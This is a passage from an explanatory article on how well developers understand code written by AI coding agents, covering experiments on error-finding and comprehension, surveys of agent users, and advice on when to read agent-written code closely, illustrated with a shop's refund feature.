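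All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot's help. The two groups did about equally well. Further analysis suggests that the agent's users started with better code but found it harder to extend because they understood it less well, and that these two effects cancelled out.

This experiment mainly compares writing code with delegating it, so it shows less about the value of reading code. Its best evidence on reading is a comparison among the agent's users. The seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who at some point let changes through automatically averaged 62%. The file-by-file group knew more about web programming beforehand. It still scored higher after an adjustment for this, but the groups are tiny. Even the file-by-file group scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%.

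Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three short programming tasks. Each participant solved one task by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Later in the same session, participants searched all three programs for planted errors, such as altered conditions similar to the shop's reversed comparison.

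| Measure | Written by hand | Written with AI | Only the description read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Seconds per error found, adjusted | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of reported errors that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The last column resembles the situation of someone who approved the page of refund rules without reading the code and must now find out why customers are receiving too much money. Participants in that situation took about twice as long per error as they did with code they had produced using AI, and they still missed a third of the errors. Programming with AI slowed the search for errors much less, adding about 30 seconds, and it cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15.

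Each task involved only one method, a named block of code, and participants searched for the errors while the programs were fresh in their minds. They said they found 59% of the errors in their hand-written code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code written with AI. That advantage would presumably fade over months, but several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the task.

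Oertel and colleagues summarise other experiments with mixed results. Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had delegated the coding. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between people working with and without AI. In a study of 15 participants by Qiao and colleagues, GitHub Copilot helped people perform better on existing code but did not improve their understanding of it. Participants who frequently checked results understood more.

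In the experiments by Oertel et al. and Balepur et al., people's ratings of their own understanding correlated with their measured understanding. The low confidence that respondents reported in the LeadDev survey therefore probably reflects a real gap in understanding. But neither experiment asked anyone to judge an architecture, and someone who can't recall a function's purpose might still see that the shop has two refund records.

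### Whether plans and selective reading are enough

Supporters of reviewing at a higher level can reply that nobody needs to understand every line. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code of Anthropic's own coding agent, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in this working. Still, most developers of any large program written by people know only some of its parts, though a part that nobody knows is a harder case.

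An interviewee in Stolze and Strässle's study, who is also one of its co-authors, proposes a lower standard called operational explainability. Under this standard, people don't need to keep the code in their heads, as long as they can use diagrams, logs and plans to work out what the system is doing when they have to. Some evidence suggests that such aids shift attention to the right level. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Chou and colleagues with 16 participants, in which showing an agent-written project as a graph shifted developers' understanding towards the relationships between its components. For the shop, a graph showing two refund tables might be more useful than both files of code.

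Newcomers may also be able to understand parts of the code that the original developers never understood. Stolze and Strässle cite an experiment with 151 professional developers, some of whom extended code that others had written with or without AI assistance. The AI-assisted code was not significantly harder to work on. Developers had helped write that code, though, so the result may not extend to code that an agent wrote and nobody read.

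Design documents will preserve understanding only if people think about them. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compares the writings of four early adopters from 2025 with a survey of 242 people in August and September 2026. The early adopters treated planning as a human task, but agent users in the survey preferred to share it about equally with the agent. A developer who approves an agent's plan without questioning it may learn as little as a student who lets every edit through.

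Selective reading can cover some of what plans leave out. All four early adopters matched the depth of their review to the risk, and one, Peter Steinberger, kept ownership of his projects by directing the architecture and checking only selected code. The error-finding experiment suggests also considering how often people will need to return to the code. If reading part of a program once gave the same advantage as having produced it with AI, the reader would later need about half as long to find each error in that part. If finding an error in unread code took an hour, someone who spent an hour reading the code first would recover the time after two errors. This estimate is optimistic because people forget, but it favours reading code that a team will often have to repair over code it will soon throw away.

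An interviewee in Stolze and Strässle's study said that a short-lived prototype may not need anyone to understand its individual lines, while a database migration, or a feature that must recover quickly after a failure, requires precise understanding of every statement. The shop could apply the same distinction within the refund feature by reading every line that moves money or changes the orders table, and relying on a plan for the page that displays past refunds.
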